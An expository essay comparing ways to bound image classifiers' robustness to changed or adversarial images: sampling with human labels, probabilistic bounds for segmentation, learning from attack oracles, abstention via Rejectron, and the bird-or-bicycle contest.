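To find out how often a classifier fails on changed pictures of cats, we can fix a source of changed images, such as a generator with random codes, and draw images from it. People discard the images that no longer show a cat, and we run the classifier on the rest.

If the classifier fails on a share p of such images, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is

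(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. So if 300 confirmed images produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. One error would raise this limit to about 1.6%. Without errors, the limit is roughly 3/n, so reaching 0.01% takes 30,000 confirmed images. Song and colleagues used five judges per image, which would mean collecting 150,000 answers.

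People can judge fewer images if they look only at those where the classifier's label differs from the original. Suppose the label changes on 40 of 30,000 generated images, and people find that none of the 40 still shows a cat. Then there are no confirmed failures in 30,000 draws, and people had to judge only 40 images. The limit of 0.01% now applies to all generated images, including those that no longer show a cat. A generator that always erased the cat would also pass this test, so people should check a random sample of the generated images to see how many still show one.

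None of this protects against an attacker who searches for failures. If the classifier fails on 0.1% of the source's images, 300 draws have a 74% chance of missing every failure. An attacker who draws from the same source needs about 1,000 tries on average to find one, and probably far fewer with knowledge of the network. The attacker can then submit that image repeatedly, and the classifier will fail every time even though the bound was correct. The attacker can also use pictures that the source never produces. Randomized smoothing also relies on sampling, but its proof limits how much an attack can change the probabilities, whereas here the attacker can replace the whole distribution.

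### A newer bound of the same strength

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies a bound of this type to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. The method draws m changed versions of an image and scores each by how much the network's outputs differ from their usual values. It takes the ℓ-th smallest score as a limit. At least a fraction 1 − ε of new draws will stay within that limit, with a confidence that depends on m and ℓ.

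If ℓ = m, so that the limit is the highest score seen, the confidence is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ.

For m = 300 and ε = 1%, this gives 95.1%, the same as the calculation above, so the method is no sharper. In their main experiments, Hashemi and colleagues used the second-highest of 8,000 scores as the limit, which gives 99.7% confidence that at least 99.9% of new draws stay within it.

The bound has the advantage of covering all pixels together. A street scene in one of their datasets has 720 × 960 = 691,200 pixels. If each pixel had its own guarantee with a 0.1% chance of failure, the chances would add up to far more than 100%, so the combined guarantee would be meaningless. Hashemi and colleagues instead score each draw by its largest deviation over all the outputs, after scaling the deviations to make them comparable, so they need only one statistical guarantee. To keep the limits tight, they first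 approximate each output by a mixture of outputs from earlier draws and score only the remaining difference. Verification took 18.3 minutes on average for the street-scene network.

Hashemi and colleagues also compare the simpler version of their method, without the mixtures, with two smoothing methods for segmentation. For changes within a Euclidean distance of 0.82, their method left about 0.08% of pixels undecided, while the smoothing methods left 28% and 39%. But as they acknowledge, the smoothing guarantees cover every change within that distance, while theirs covers changes drawn at random from that range. When the input has millions of dimensions, a random change like this looks like faint static, which networks usually tolerate, so much of the gap probably comes from the weaker guarantee.

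Their method also needs a formal set to draw from, and it compares the network's answers with its answer on the original image, not with human labels. The statistics would work just as well on images that people have confirmed, and would then give a lower bound on the margins of most such images. If the smallest margin among 300 confirmed cats is 0.4, we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of further cats from the same source have a margin of 0.4 or more.

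### Learning from an attacker's successes

Sampling measures a classifier that has already been trained. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, ask whether a program can learn a robust classifier without a description of the perturbation set. They replace the description with a perfect attack oracle, which is different from the labelling oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled image, the attack oracle either returns an image from the perturbation set that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that none exists.

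Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, queries the attack oracle about each training image in turn. When the oracle returns an image that the classifier gets wrong, the algorithm corrects the classifier using that image and its label. It stops after a complete pass without a mistake.

For example, suppose there are only 1,024 candidate classifiers, and one of them is right on every allowed version of every image. The algorithm can take a majority vote of the candidates and remove those that turn out to be wrong. Whenever the vote is wrong, it removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so the vote can be wrong at most ten times. Every pass through the training images except the last contains a mistake, so with 1,000 images the algorithm finishes after at most 11 passes and 11,000 queries.

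The result also carries over to new images. The final classifier depends on at most ten of the 1,000 training images, so the other 990 serve much like a test that it has passed. Montasser and colleagues prove this more generally for any family of two-class classifiers with a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the smallest worst-case number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee. With enough training images, the learned classifier is, with high probability, right on all allowed versions of nearly every new image. The number of training images required grows in proportion to the Littlestone dimension.

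This is much stronger than a sampling bound because it covers the worst image in each perturbation set. A second algorithm in the paper often needs fewer training images but may need exponentially more queries. Montasser and colleagues also show that every algorithm needs some queries to the oracle, and for certain families the minimum grows in proportion to the Littlestone dimension. Knowing the exact distribution of ordinary images doesn't remove this requirement.

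A modern network with 25 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2 to the power of 800 million possible settings. The halving argument therefore allows 800 million mistakes, too many for the guarantee to be useful, and no computer could hold a vote among all those settings. The true Littlestone dimension may be smaller, but Montasser and colleagues describe their methods as perhaps not easy to implement at this stage.

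### Why a person is not an attack oracle

People can do half of what the attack oracle does. They can recognize that a picture the classifier calls a dog is still a cat, but they cannot confirm by inspecting a classifier that it gets every cat picture right.

For the human-defined set, that confirmation would be a full certificate, so the theorem would assume what it is meant to provide. Nobody knows how to produce such a certificate. Montasser and colleagues note that a set such as "images indistinguishable to the human eye" has no perfect attack oracle, only approximations. Programming a perfect oracle requires a description of the set, and even for simple sets the computation is generally intractable.

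They therefore also study real attackers, who may fail to find some of the classifier's mistakes. In this version, the classifier is already in use. After each successful attack, the learner receives the picture and its true label and updates the classifier. The number of successful attacks then never exceeds the learner's worst-case number of mistakes, whatever the perturbation set and the attacker's strategy. In the example with 1,024 candidates, the attacker can succeed at most ten times.

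People can do the judging this guarantee requires, because they only have to label one picture at a time. But somebody must notice every successful attack, and by then it has already done damage. At least one candidate must also label every picture the attacker submits correctly. For the network with 25 million weights, the guarantee allows up to 800 million successful attacks, which is too many to protect it.

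If the attacker is a fixed program that doesn't adapt, the learner can train against it in advance and reach a low error rate on its future attacks. This result does not apply to attacks from a different program.

### Letting the classifier decline

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) drop the perturbation set in *Beyond Perturbations*. People label the training images, and the attacker, who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, may then submit any images. In return, the classifier may refuse to label some images, and it sees the whole unlabeled test batch before deciding which to refuse.

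The method must be able to leave images unlabeled, because if all training images show the same thing, no method can determine the labels of very different pictures. It must also have access to the batch before choosing which images to leave unlabeled. Otherwise, an attacker who finds one image it mislabels can fill the batch with copies of that image.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then looks for a second classifier from the same family that agrees with h on the training images but disagrees with it on many test images. If it finds one, it refuses to classify every image on which the two disagree, and searches again. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test images.

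Suppose the family consists of all rules that call a photograph "day" if its average brightness is above some threshold. The night photographs in training are all below 0.3 and the day photographs are all above 0.6, and h uses a threshold of 0.45. An attacker submits a batch of 1,000 images, and 500 of them have a brightness between 0.45 and 0.55. A rule with a threshold of 0.55 fits the training images equally well and gives the opposite answer on all 500, so Rejectron rejects them. If only three images in the batch lay between 0.3 and 0.6 and ε were 1%, Rejectron would label them and might get all three wrong.

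To prove the error bound, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true labelling rule belongs to the family, so it agrees with h on the training images. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted test images, the true rule would be a rival that disagrees with h often enough, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

The bound on refusals holds because Rejectron never refuses a training image. Unmodified test images come from the same distribution, so a fairly simple rule that accepts every training image will also accept most unmodified test images.

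For n training images and n test images, both the share of errors in the batch and the share of refusals among the original, unmodified images are at most

√( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ),

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the family, the largest number of images that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. For the brightness rules d is 1. With d = 10 and a million images of each kind, the limit is about 2%. With d at one million, which is modest for a neural network, a limit of 10% would take almost 7 billion labelled training images and as many test images.

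### What the abstention bound leaves open

The 2% is a share of the whole batch, so the theorem allows about 20,000 errors in a million images. An attacker who modifies fewer images than that could succeed with every one of them without contradicting the theorem, so it doesn't protect against a single malicious image.

The bound on refusals doesn't cover modified images. If an attacker slightly darkens 30% of the photographs, the classifier may refuse all of those images, whereas a brightness certificate would guarantee an answer for them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no absolute limit on refusals is possible when the attacker can choose the images freely.

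The requirement that a family of limited complexity contain a perfect classifier is also a strong assumption when the true rule is human judgment. Goldwasser and colleagues relax it by allowing the best rule in the family to be wrong on a known share η of the images. The combined rate of errors and refusals then can't be guaranteed to fall below the order of √η, so if the best rule is wrong on 1% of images, the combined rate can be roughly 10%. They also prove that for some families the dependence on √(d/n) is unavoidable, so a better algorithm wouldn't greatly reduce the number of images needed.

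Their experiments are small and use handwritten letters. In one, the attacker repeats letters that the classifier gets wrong. In the other, the classifier is trained only on lower-case letters, and the test batch includes capitals. URejectron, a variant that chooses what to refuse without using any labels, kept high accuracy and refused mostly the repeated letters or the capitals.

Many systems also can't wait for a batch of pictures. A car, for example, has to react to each one as it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that refusals can still help afterwards, for instance if a website rechecks each day's uploads at night and sends the suspicious ones to a person.

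### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing defences with a public contest in which attackers could submit any image. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, which people do easily and networks could already do perfectly on ordinary test photographs.

A defender submits a model that labels each image "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". To qualify, the model must correctly label at least 80% of a private collection of ordinary photographs, so it can't abstain every time. It may abstain on any other image, but it must never make a confident mistake, which means labeling a clear bird as a bicycle or the reverse.

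Attackers receive the model's code and weights. At least three people check each submitted image, which counts only if all of them are certain that it shows one of the two objects and not the other. The object must also be real, be fully visible and fill at least half of the picture. One confident mistake on such an image breaks the defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money, and attackers would share the rest.

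This procedure needs no perturbation set, because people judge each image after the attacker has made it. However, its rules narrow the task by excluding some images that belong to the human-defined set, such as a drawing of a bird or a bird half hidden by a branch.

The warm-up used three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that rotated and shifted the picture. Brown and colleagues warned that a defence could pass it without being robust, and built such a defence as an example. They added random noise to the input and hid the model's scores, which stopped both pixel attacks by removing the information they needed.

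An undefended network scored 92.2% on the rotated and shifted images, but only 1.6% and 4.0% on the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% on all three. These figures come from the project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. According to that description, last updated in April 2020, the organizers were checking this result and preparing to launch the full contest.

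The full contest apparently never took place. A listing of the project's code (*unrestricted adversarial examples*), updated in December 2025, gives September 17, 2020 as the date of the last change. The project's description lists no winner of the main prize and includes no announcement that the contest has closed.

It seems to have had no direct successor for image classifiers by 2026. SCOOTER, a 2025 framework by Fazlija and colleagues, also uses human judges, but it tests whether attacks produce valid images and doesn't offer defences to break. Unrestricted attacks have meanwhile become normal in research on language models, where testers usually allow any input because any text might lead the model to break a safety rule.

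If a defence had survived the 90 days, that would have been evidence in its favour, but not proof. Attackers don't choose their images at random, so the formula for 300 images wouldn't apply, and the failed attacks couldn't be converted into a failure rate. The attackers might have run out of time or missed a method that someone published a month later.

A model could also win without recognizing changed birds, for example by abstaining on every rotated photograph. A rotation certificate, by contrast, requires the model to keep giving the right answer.

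### The four approaches compared

The entry for learning from attacks refers to the version with a perfect attack oracle.

| Approach | What it assumes | What one may conclude | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling with human labels | Independent draws from a fixed source, and correct labels from people | After 300 confirmed images without an error, a failure rate below about 1% on that source, with 95% confidence | Nobody who searches for failures |
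| Learning from attacks | A perfect attack oracle, a finite Littlestone dimension, and a classifier in the family that is right on the whole perturbation set | For nearly all new images, no image in the perturbation set fools the classifier | Any attacker who stays within the oracle's perturbation set |
| Abstention | A true labelling rule from a family of limited complexity, and a large batch of unlabelled test images | Few errors as a share of the batch, and few refusals of unmodified images | An attacker who knows the classifier and may submit anything, but only as far as the batch average goes |
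| Contest | Capable attackers who make a serious effort, and judges who agree on the class | Nobody submitted a valid image that broke the defence in 90 days | The people who took part, with the methods they tried |
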